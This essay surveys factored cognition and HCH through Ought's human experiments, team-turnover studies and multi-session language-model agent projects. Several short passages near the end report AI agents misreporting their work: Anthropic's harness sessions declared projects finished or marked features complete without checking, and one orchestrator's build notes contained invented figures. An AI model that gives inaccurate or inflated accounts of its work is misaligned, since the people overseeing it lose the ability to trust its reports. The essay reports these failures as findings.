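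Longer arguments also did not clearly beat a single set of quotations. The difference between the last two rows is small, and some judges of the longer arguments saw up to 400 characters of narrower claims, while the others saw 200 characters of quotations. HCH depends on gains from adding levels, and this experiment had too few levels to show whether those gains continue. Ought hoped that arguments with five levels would eventually work for whole collections of books.

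When every step must pass, a longer argument is more likely to be rejected even if it is sound. If judges independently pass each sound step 81% of the time, which is close to the best result for true claims, a sound four-step argument survives 43% of the time. For a sound 100-step argument to survive as often, they would have to pass each step more than 99% of the time. A tree would need either very reliable workers or a way to recover from their mistakes.

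### Evidence that no single quotation contained

Many of the mistakes concerned details that would have been obvious to anyone who had read the review. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats" as an insult to immature adults. Other parts of the review made their age clear, such as a mention that one was a college graduate. But the second expert could not fit enough of this into a short quotation, so the judges never saw it.

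Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the whole review. In Ought's notation, many false claims had this pattern:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The quotation alone made the claim seem more than 60% likely, but someone who knew the context would put it below 10%. That context was sometimes spread across a 5,000-character review, while quotations were limited to about 200 characters.

In other cases, the judges had what they needed but missed a gap in the argument. One claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The narrower claims were that the film made political statements and that the critic was excited the film was spreading. Neither connected the critic's excitement to the politics, and the review actually praised the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could only quote the review in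 rebuttal, and so had no way to point out what was missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed.

True claims were rejected for similar reasons. One review describes a woman who deals with an old racist at work, sits in traffic behind a smoky truck and meets a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her new book. Each sentence alone reveals little about the quality of the film, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Such indirect evidence contributed to six of the 12 wrong rejections, and mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight.

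Ought suggested several remedies, including larger trees and rebuttals that could state an argument in words. The judges also had no way to ask questions, such as the age of the activists, as an HCH node could. The failures are therefore stronger evidence about very short, fixed arguments than about HCH in general. They do show how a reader can form an overall impression from many small cues that would persuade no one individually. A person who works on a problem for months gathers many more such cues, and the people in a tree would have to write down the ones that matter before knowing which they are.

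Judges often disagreed sharply about the same step. The best setting for the longer arguments used the first percentile, so in practice the most sceptical judge decided whether a step passed. Copies of one person wouldn't disagree in this way, which would make a tree more predictable but remove the safeguard of a more sceptical judge.

Ought tried to keep judges from using what they remembered from earlier steps. It had too few participants to give everyone a different argument, so it asked people whether earlier steps had influenced them and discarded their judgments if they said yes. A firm would normally want its reviewers to notice connections between steps, but this experiment aimed to learn what people could do without them.

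### Why the experiments ended

In June 2019, Stuhlmüller said it had taken about six months to find an experiment that could provide useful evidence. He hoped to have relatively conclusive results for a limited set of questions within another year or so. But Ought wrapped up its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, according to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*. Ought's *Updates*, the list of its public reports, includes no later experiment in which people worked as the nodes of a tree. No experiment had decisively tested the hypothesis, and the larger trees that might have done so never appeared.

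Ought turned to software called Elicit, which first helped people make forecasts and later helped researchers find and analyse scientific papers, but it kept the idea of splitting up thought. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argued that AI developers should supervise the steps by which a system reaches an answer as well as, or instead of, the final result. For long tasks, developers would first have to break the work into short tasks that make sense separately. This is factored cognition with trained models doing much of the work that Ought had once given to volunteers.

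In *AMA Ought*, an August 2022 question session, the staff gave the example of asking whether a study was double-blind. Elicit could divide this into smaller questions, down to whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. People had already worked out what to look for, and the software could apply the same procedure to thousands of papers. The earlier experiments had left open the harder case, in which short-lived workers have to discover the procedure themselves.

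Ought (2023) announced in September that Elicit had become a separate company with $9 million in funding and most of Ought's former staff. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume its work if Elicit made money for its investors.

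## Laboratory and crowdwork experiments on changing teams

Ought had no control group for its relay, so it couldn't tell how much the constant change of players had hurt performance. Psychologists had already made a cleaner comparison in the 1990s, in experiments with transistor radios.

### Building a radio with new partners

In *Group versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a transistor radio, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in a group of three, first to recall the procedure and then to build a radio. People who had learned in a group returned to the same group, while those who had learned alone were put into new groups.

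The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios. Liang and colleagues analysed videotapes of the groups at work and attributed most of the advantage to transactive memory, the shared directory of who knows what. Groups with a good directory divided up the remembering, so each member knew some part of the assembly especially well. Their members also worked together efficiently and trusted each other's knowledge of the radio.

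But these groups had also practised working together, and their members may simply have liked one another more. Moreland and Argote, with Ranjani Krishnan, later added two conditions to test these explanations. In one, people trained alone and then did a team-building exercise. In the other, people trained in groups, but the experimenters reshuffled the groups before the test. Neither kind of group did better than groups whose members had only trained alone. The reshuffled people knew how to build a radio and had practised doing it with others, so they lacked knowledge of their particular partners.

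Written information could supply much of that knowledge. In another experiment, Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky (2000) had people train alone, then told some groups in writing how good each member was at different parts of the task. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together.

The right kind of general teamwork training may help too. Prichard and Ashleigh (2007), in *The effects of team-skills training on transactive memory and performance*, trained teams in problem-solving, setting goals, getting on with one another and allocating roles. These teams developed better transactive memory and performed better than untrained teams. Teams can apparently learn to build the directory faster, but the reshuffled radio groups had no such training, only some experience of being in a group. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in a review of the research, report that laboratory and field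 studies consistently link transactive memory to better performance. In the field, though, success may also lead colleagues to trust one another.

HCH avoids most of the harm that these experiments measured, because copies already know one another's strengths. But copies lack an advantage of the radio groups, whose members could remember different steps and supply those that others had forgotten. Three copies who have studied the same instructions will probably forget the same steps.

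### A wheel that improved while its makers learned little

The people in the radio experiments still remembered the training when they lost their partners. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi went further in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019) by repeatedly replacing the only worker and letting each one leave a very short record.

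Participants had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, which makes 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. Two things determine the speed. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin. The wheel also starts faster if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side. These conflict because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass makes the wheel harder to spin.

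Derex and colleagues arranged 70 French students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and then left, and the next received the settings and speeds of the last two wheels. Pay depended partly on how well the next student did, so everyone had a reason to leave good wheels behind. After the five tries, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or that the two would be equally fast. Random guessing would get about 3.3 of the ten right.

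| | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last try (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Average score out of 10 on the test of understanding | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap in 25 tries, but participants' understanding didn't improve.

A student might inherit one wheel that ran at 135 and another that ran at 140, where the only difference is that the faster wheel's top weight is two notches further out. The student can try a third notch and pass on whichever setting is faster. Wheels can improve this way without anyone in the chain knowing what a centre of mass is. However, the students had useful hunches from the start, since most of their wheels had a centre of mass at the axle or in the favourable quarter.

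Another 70 students, in 14 more chains, could also pass on a theory of up to 340 characters, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". Their wheels improved at about the same rate, and their understanding again barely changed, though the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about keeping the weights close to the axle, 17 received one about the centre of mass, only six received one about both, and 18 received one about neither.

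The theories changed what people tried. Students who had read that weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. Compared with students who had inherited no theory, they then did better on the test questions about that principle but worse on those about the centre of mass. Students with a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. The cause was probably the range of wheels they had seen, since students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their understanding. The researchers hadn't planned this part of the analysis, so it is less secure than the main result. They expected such narrowing to do more harm in problems with many factors, where understanding one better can't make up for missing all the others.

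A parent in an HCH tree could easily do similar harm. The parent often has a hunch about the answer and may build it into the question, so the child looks only where the hunch suggests. Giving at least some children the results without the hunch would reduce the risk.

The chains also qualify the lesson of Fogbank, the weapons material whose makers didn't know which impurity made it work. A written record can preserve something that nobody understands, as long as it includes the detail that matters. The wheel's record was certain to include that detail because the wheel had only four settings. This record, two lists of four numbers and two speeds, would fit easily into a question in weak HCH.

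But each student also had a track that showed how fast the wheel was. An HCH tree can get comparable feedback when a node can run a calculation or check a proof, but a node judging which research direction is promising has nothing to measure. The chains in Derex and colleagues' experiment show that progress can survive a complete change of workers. But nobody had 25 tries in a row, so the experiment doesn't show how much further one person might have got.

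### Articles that nobody held in their head

The wheel was small enough for one person to see all of it. A group at Carnegie Mellon University and the engineering company Bosch tried something closer to factored cognition, writing a long article whose parts have to fit together. *The Knowledge Accelerator* (Hahn and colleagues, 2016) describes their system, in which many people research and write the article through small tasks, each seeing only a part of it. Earlier systems for such work, including Wikipedia, relied on a few people to keep track of the whole.

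The workers were non-experts from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The 11 questions they worked on included how to unclog a bathroom drain, how to fix a PlayStation 3 that shows a solid yellow light, and which day trips to take from Barcelona. Workers gathered information from the web, and a machine-learning program called Alloy sorted it into categories. The system used these categories to structure the article and issue further tasks.

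*Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice 2016), the university's account of the project, reports that paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison web pages. These pages included the top five Google results and the sources that workers had cited more than three times, some of them written by well-known experts. Travel sites were the exception, which Aniket Kittur, one of the researchers, attributed to their commercial importance. Each article cost about $100. Kittur thought a plain list of findings could be much cheaper, so combining the pieces into a coherent article probably accounted for a good part of the cost.

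This is a better result than anything Ought got from its groups, but the questions were easier in one important way, because people with experience of drains and consoles had already put the answers on the web. The workers had to find, compare and arrange those answers. The reviewers judged the resulting articles rather than consoles repaired by following them.

The researchers, not the workers, designed the process. They chose the small tasks, built the software that connected them, and could reuse the same procedure for every question. Ought had concluded that somebody needs concentrated time to work out a strategy, and the researchers had spent that time before the first worker arrived. An HCH tree would have the same advantage only with procedures that its person had studied before being copied.

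Software kept track of the whole article, so no person had to, and it stayed in place as workers came and went. Spice describes the software as forming a structure from its "emerging understanding of the topic". In a tree without such software, a node would have to sort the material and could see only as much of it as it had time to read.

### Companies that lasted six weeks

Fixed procedures worked less well when the goal was to invent something. Researchers at Stanford University had earlier organised online experts into "flash teams", which followed a sequence of tasks planned in advance. In pilots for their next study, flash teams kept failing at complex, open-ended projects because no one could fully divide the work before it began. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) therefore copied the structure of a firm.

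A firm's employees normally get better at working together over time, but people who meet online for a single project can't rely on that. Valentine and colleagues borrowed a solution from film crews and disaster teams, whose members often start work as strangers. A sound operator who joins a new crew knows what the director does and will expect, because those roles are much the same on every set. The researchers' software, Foundry, let a leader define roles, arrange them in a hierarchy and hire people for them from an online marketplace.

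The study had three leaders from outside the research team, each with a budget and a six-week deadline. A medical student wanted software for ambulance crews to report injuries before they reached the hospital. A team of game makers wanted a storytelling card game with its own app, and a member of the consulting firm Accenture's technology lab wanted a website for planning client workshops. Together they hired 93 workers, who did 639 tasks in 3,261 hours and cost about $89,000. All three met their deadlines. Expert reviewers judged that the products met their goals and were at least average for projects of their size.

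The plans changed constantly. Any worker could copy the current plan, edit it and ask the person one level up to accept the changes. The three organisations made 566 changes this way, and team leads proposed 68% of them. (The paper's text gives the share as 22% for ordinary workers and 9% for the organisations' leaders, but its breakdown by organisation implies the reverse.) When users tested the ambulance software, for example, they found that it didn't suit the most serious injuries, so the team leads added 15 redesign tasks that no one could have planned on the first day.

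Foundry took less than five minutes to show a newcomer their role, their place in the organisation and their first task. That is a small part of a typical three-hour task, but it would use up to half of a ten-minute turn in Ought's relay. Workers also stayed for more than one task, averaging 35 hours each, although some must have worked far more than others.

Knowledge of particular people still mattered. Accenture's project leader disliked one designer's mock-ups but noticed that the designer led others well, so he put him in charge of the design team and gave his drawing work to three colleagues. Another team was led by a programmer who struggled to plan for it, so the project leader replaced him as leader and kept him on to write code. In the ambulance project, a programmer who showed unusual skill became head of his team after a day. Roles let strangers start work quickly, but the leaders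 then learned who was good at what, much as the radio groups had.

The leaders, the current plan with its roles and tasks, and a searchable record of messages and decisions lasted for the whole six weeks. Individual workers could leave, and when a family emergency took a programmer away from the Accenture project, the leader advertised for others with the same skill.

Valentine and colleagues set out only to show that such organisations were possible, so they didn't compare them with ordinary firms or with versions in which the leader changed. They also helped the leaders use Foundry but didn't make decisions for them.

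### What stayed when people left

The experiments kept knowledge in different places, and HCH can copy some of these arrangements more easily than others.

| Experiment | What carried the knowledge | In weak HCH | In strong HCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Partners who knew one another's strengths | Free for abilities, but nodes cannot become specialists | Saved nodes can specialise if someone keeps a directory |
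| Wheel | The settings and speeds of the last two wheels | Fits in a question, but needs a way to test each result | The same, with every earlier wheel behind pointers |
| Knowledge Accelerator | A workflow from the researchers, and software that kept and sorted the findings | The workflow, if the person knows it or a question explains it | Also the findings, in a new version after each change |
| Flash organizations | Roles, a shared plan, written records and lasting leaders | Roles, as instructions in a question | Roles and records; leaders only through repeated returns to the same node |

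HCH can easily copy roles. A parent can ask one node to find a proof and another to look for mistakes in it, and both will understand these jobs exactly as the parent does. HCH can also easily copy a workflow that somebody has already designed. But a node can read one answer before deciding what to ask next, so HCH doesn't depend on a fixed workflow, and in that respect it is more like a flash organization than a flash team.

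A lasting coordinator is much harder to provide. The root of an HCH tree lasts from the first question to the last answer, since waiting doesn't count towards its time, but it can think for only *t* in total. A flash organization's leader who worked ten hours a week would work 60 hours over the six weeks. A root with one eight-hour day would have to deal with the surprises, judge the results and revise the plan in less than a seventh of that time. It could delegate much of this, as the leader of the ambulance project did, but each delegate would have the same time limit.

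The coordinator could also hand over to a successor every day, with notes, as in Ought's relay. None of these experiments had a coordinator do that. Two of the flash organizations replaced team leads partway through, but each new lead had already been working on the team.

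## Language models run as short-lived workers

Language models already work much as Ought's relay programmers did, with one short-lived worker handing over to the next. A language model is a program that continues a text. Each run, or session, starts with what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights. It then builds up a context, which is all the text the model can currently read: its instructions, the files it has opened, the results of its calculations and everything it has written. When the session ends, the context disappears, and the next session starts from the same weights.

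A session therefore resembles a node. The weights supply its prior knowledge, the context window holds its working context, and nothing it learns carries over to the next session by itself. Two sessions of one model are also much closer to true copies than Ought's volunteers were. Software can freeze a session while it waits for an answer, which Ought couldn't do with people. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such a design, in which the model opens a fresh context for a sub-problem, solves it there and returns only the answer. A stack stores the parent's text in the meantime, so the parent resumes with its context intact.

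But sessions don't have to be short. Large models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) at once. A session with access to files can read and change what earlier sessions left, which isn't allowed even in strong HCH. A model's output is partly random, so two sessions may answer the same question differently, while ideal copies of a person would give the same answer. A model's weights also hold facts from far more fields than any one person has studied, so a tree of copies of one person might fail at a task that a tree of sessions can do.

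### GPT-3 does sums in pieces

The research group EleutherAI tested factored cognition on GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020 that was bad at arithmetic. In one condition, GPT-3 had to answer problems such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 directly. In another, it received ten worked examples of simplifying an expression step by step, then wrote out its own steps: (9 + −2 × 7) × 6, then (9 + −14) × 6, then −5 × 6, then −30.

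Writing out the steps raised GPT-3's accuracy on the simplest expressions from 15% to 66%. With two levels of nesting, accuracy rose from 4% to 39%, and with three, from 2% to 17%. But GPT-3 wrote all the steps in one response and could read every earlier step, so it worked more like a person with scrap paper than like an HCH tree.

A second experiment split each problem across separate calls. Suppose f(x) = 4(x − 1) + 4(x + 2) and g(x) = 5f(x + 2) + 2f(x − 1). To find g(3), one call lists the values needed, f(5) and f(2). Other calls calculate these as 44 and 20, and a further call combines them into 5 × 44 + 2 × 20 = 260. This procedure got 22% of the easiest problems right, compared with 3% for direct answers, but less than 1% of the hardest. Some of the worked examples that EleutherAI published for this task contain mistakes, which may have lowered the scores. One gives f(5) as 5 and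 then uses the correct value, 44.

Example solutions broken into steps didn't help GPT-3 with MathQA, a collection of word problems with five possible answers each. It scored between 20.8% and 22.5% with or without them, and guessing would get 20%. EleutherAI suspected that the problems were badly written and that the example solutions left out the hard part, which was getting from the story to the calculation. In a question about a journey, for example, the solver has to see that it calls for distance = speed × time before the calculation can be split into steps.

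### A million moves without a mistake

EleutherAI also noticed that one wrong step often spoiled an otherwise correct answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by having several sessions do each step and vote. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks.

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier work, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

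The models apparently failed more from occasional slips than from not understanding the puzzle. In experiments for *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models received an explicit rule for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with scrambled labels and had to list the first moves in a single answer. Their accuracy fell as the list grew longer, as expected if small random errors were accumulating.

MAKER used a fresh session for every move. Each session received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a two-part rule:

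- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The session returned its move and the new positions, which the software passed to the next session. For each move, MAKER collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The chance that the vote picks the wrong move is then

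1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

With p at 99%, p / (1 − p) is 99, and the figures for the whole puzzle are:

| Required lead, k | Chance that a given move is wrong | Expected wrong moves | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96,059,602 | 0.01 | 99% |

With a required lead of three votes (k = 3), the chance of finishing exactly one million moves without an error is 36%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times rarer, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

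MAKER ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, and required a lead of three votes. That was enough because the model's short answers were wrong only about once in a thousand. MAKER made more than three million calls and got every move right.

The calculation depends on different sessions making different mistakes. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But the errors weren't perfectly independent, since one move in the full run needed 18 votes for no obvious reason. MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers often came from sessions whose reasoning had become confused and repetitive.

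True copies of a person would gain nothing from such a vote, because they would all give the same answer unless the parent varied the question. Voting also lowers accuracy when most workers are wrong. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and there is one popular wrong answer, requiring a lead of three reduces the chance of a correct result to 23%. Ought's film-review judges often made mistakes because a quotation left out context they needed, and more votes from people with the same quotation would not have supplied it.

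Very short working lives were an advantage here. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of the task rises exponentially with the number of moves each session makes, because a session's vote is useful only if all its moves are right. At 99% accuracy per move and the same required lead, doing the task in sessions of 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much as doing it in sessions of one move.

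But the researchers gave every session the rule, so no worker in the chain had to discover it. Meyerson and colleagues did this deliberately to separate "execution" from "insight", and note that models often suggest the same rule when they aren't given one. Workers on this puzzle also have unusually little to hand over. The next worker needs only the positions of 20 disks and the last move, so *r*, the time a newcomer needs to catch up, is close to zero. MAKER is strong evidence that workers without memory can carry out a very long procedure, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could have invented it.

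In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues left more of the method to the model. Some sessions proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler tasks, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on the parts. With enough votes, the system got every multiplication of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But long multiplication is widely taught in schools, so the model's training data probably included many descriptions of how to split it. Meyerson and colleagues consider the central open question to be whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly split this way.

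### Models that call themselves

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way for a model to work on texts too long for it to read. Software stores the text in a programming environment and gives the model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code to search the text, split it up and send pieces to other sessions.

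Suppose the text is a list of 3,000 questions, and the task is to count those about places. The top session can write a short loop that asks a fresh session whether each question is about a place, using a new session each time, and adds up the answers. No session reads the whole list. The stored text works like material behind a pointer in strong HCH, except that the code can also change what it has stored.

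The researchers varied how many levels of calls the system could make. Two of their tests used OOLONG, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) in which the answer depends on nearly every line of a long text. In a harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, it depends on nearly every pair of lines. The scores are out of 100:

| Set-up | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
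|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the text directly | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Stored text, no calls to other sessions | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

With GPT-5 at the top and the smaller GPT-5-mini below it, extra levels helped a good deal on OOLONG-Pairs. HCH needs this kind of gain from depth, which Ought's trees were too small to show, but OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions. With Qwen3-Coder, an openly available model, more than one level usually made results worse. It often wrote faulty code, and the sessions below it added more faults when they wrote code too. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports a reproduction with two other models, in which deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers and a huge increase in text.

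The top session is limited in length, like the root of an HCH tree. If each turn adds c tokens to a context that holds K, the session has at most K/c turns. GPT-5's context holds 272,000 tokens, so at 2,000 tokens a turn it would have 136 turns to direct all the work, although each turn could start thousands of calls.

Results also depend on how the top session first splits a task. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on difficult reasoning problems, with and without hints on how to split them. The model solved 26% of the mathematics problems working directly, 6% when it could call other sessions but had to decide for itself how to divide the work, and 32% when it also had hints. On computer science problems, the respective scores were 40%, 11% and 46%. On chess problems, calling other sessions raised the score from 37% to 93% even without hints. The sessions were equally short-lived with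 and without hints, so the poor results in mathematics and computer science came at least partly from dividing the work badly.

### When a team does worse than one agent

The top session in these tests had no budget limit on its calls. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four under a fixed budget. An agent is a model that repeatedly uses tools, such as web search, and reads the results before deciding what to do next. In some teams a coordinator assigned and checked the work, in others all the agents communicated with one another, and in others the agents worked separately and software combined their answers.

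The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, team and task. On average, teams did about as well as single agents, but this average hides large differences between tasks. The figures are average success rates:

| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team that talks freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
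| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

In the financial task, one agent could read the news about a merger, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could work out how the merger would affect the company's operations. The coordinator then combined their findings, which did not depend on one another.

The task was set in Minecraft, a game in which players make objects from raw materials, and each move depended on the last. A single agent that needed a stone wall looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and made the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and a second to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful. Agents working in isolation did worst, with 17%.

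These losses probably overstate the harm for HCH. The team members split the same budget and used some of it on messages, while an HCH tree can add workers without taking time from the others. But extra labour wouldn't tell the third agent any more about what the first two had seen and done. Kim and colleagues call the loss a "coordination tax", because a single agent can consult everything that has happened so far, while a team has to compress it into messages.

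They also found that using a team tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but this threshold is a rough guide at best. On the office tasks, a single agent scored well above it and free discussion still helped a little. On a set of command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time, yet adding a coordinator made results worse. Their statistical model explained a little over a third of the variation in results. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, and the software and command-line tests had only 20 problems for each combination.

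Coordinators appeared to limit the spread of mistakes. Mistakes multiplied 17-fold among isolated agents and about fourfold under a coordinator, by a measure that estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3. The measure also did not predict success once the researchers had accounted for the teams' other properties.

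When agents built web applications together, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, according to *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026). In larger teams, coordination offset the token savings.

### Software written in shifts

Agents now also work on programs that take far longer than one session to complete. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares this to a project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. A harness is the software that starts a model's sessions and gives it tools and files. Anthropic called steady progress across many sessions an open problem.

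A summary of the post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists three failures. Some sessions tried to build everything at once, ran out of context halfway through and left broken code with no explanation. Later sessions looked at the progress so far and declared the project finished. Sessions also often marked a feature complete without checking that it worked from start to finish.

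Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session prepare for the others. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, that session set up a list of features, a progress file and a repository, which stores the code and a history of every change. Each later session made a small addition and left the code working. Agents also tested the program in a web browser as a user would. The feature list seems especially useful, because a newcomer can't tell what is missing from a half-finished program just by looking at it.

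Anthropic has also found a case in which forgetting helped. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit. Engineers reset the context, which gave the agent a shorter memory but more room. The company presents this as a fix that can become outdated as models improve, so a harness built around one model's weaknesses may not suit the next one.

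A much larger project followed in early 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that he set 16 agents to work on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, and their compiler could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. The work took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). If each agent ran one session at a time, the average session lasted less than three hours.

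No coordinator lasted through the project, but the code, the tests, the agents' notes and the harness Carlini had built did. Although nobody directed the agents from hour to hour, Carlini kept learning how to organise them, and he improved the harness when something went wrong. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic tests. When the agents started compiling Linux, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had an established compiler, GCC, compile most of the files so that different agents could look for bugs in different files.

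Carlini couldn't get the agents to fix some of the compiler's defects. For example, the compiler couldn't produce the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on some processors. The project also suited workers without memory, because a C compiler has a precise specification and many existing tests, and the model had learned about compilers in training. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's (2026) summary of the review in *The Claude C Compiler*, automating the writing of code makes design and stewardship more important. Both require someone to remember why the program is the way it is.

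*How we built 58 numpy stubs in 40 hours with one orchestrator* (Konrad, 2026) describes a project that also had a lasting coordinator. The project reproduced experiments from 58 papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, using a separate worker session for each paper. A single long session, the orchestrator, handed out the work in 12 waves, and another session checked each wave for mistakes. The build took about 41 hours and cost an estimated $3,879.

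Yad Konrad typed only 40 messages to the orchestrator in that time, and eight of them changed the direction of the work. In one, he told it to stop creating a separate public branch of the repository for every paper, which had already produced 72 unwanted branches. He also asked whether everything was really finished. In his account, a long-running group of agents quickly becomes consistent with itself and then protects that consistency, so an occasional outside view is valuable. March's simulated firm had the same weakness when its staff agreed too soon. Konrad could offer an outside view because he had not spent the past day inside the project, whereas a fresh copy of the orchestrator would have had only the orchestrator's notes to go on.

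Some of the handovers failed. Three workers finished their tasks without sending a summary, and the orchestrator had to ask for one. The first set of notes on the build contained invented figures because the agent wrote it from memory, so Konrad replaced it with a set based on the recorded log. A log can therefore be worth keeping even when a person or agent has been present for the whole project.

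The accounts also indicate that remembering takes many tokens. Of the 1.13 billion tokens used in the build, 94.5% were text that the sessions had already processed and were reading again, and only about 1% were new output. A person who has understood a document doesn't reread it before every sentence, but a model needs its context available at each step, and that context is billed each time, though at a reduced rate.

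The port of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, had the most existing work to build on. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the move from the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

Sumner, who led the project, had five years' experience with Bun, which he started in 2021. The project also had the complete Zig program, which showed what the Rust version should do, and a large collection of tests. freek.dev's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* calls the rewrite mechanical and driven by those tests. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, notes that Sumner tried the process out first and had agents look for faults in one another's work. By July, the Rust version was apparently running on a great many computers.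 Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Anthropic or its employees produced three of these four accounts, and people rarely publish long descriptions of failed projects. None of the projects was repeated without the notes, or with one worker who remembered everything. But the accounts agree on what short-lived workers needed. Tests mattered most in the compiler and the port, because a new session could check whether the program worked without knowing its history. Each project also had a person who decided what was worth building and what would count as success, and who remembered those decisions.

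### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the missing memory is a serious limit. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, look into their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his business, for jobs such as rewriting transcripts. The models did these jobs passably, but he couldn't teach them to do better the way he would teach an employee.

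Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. When the first student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will learn to play this way, however good the notes become. He granted that models can learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were poor at first and improved after it saw how he rewrote them, but that improvement was lost by the next session.

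The compiler and Bun show how much workers can do with notes and tests, without such practice. They don't refute Patel's argument, because a new worker can run tests to find exactly where software fails, but no test would have shown the model what Patel wanted from a transcript. His saxophone students also lack prior knowledge that HCH could supply. If the copied person were a saxophonist, every student would already know how to play, and the notes would only have to explain their teacher's taste.

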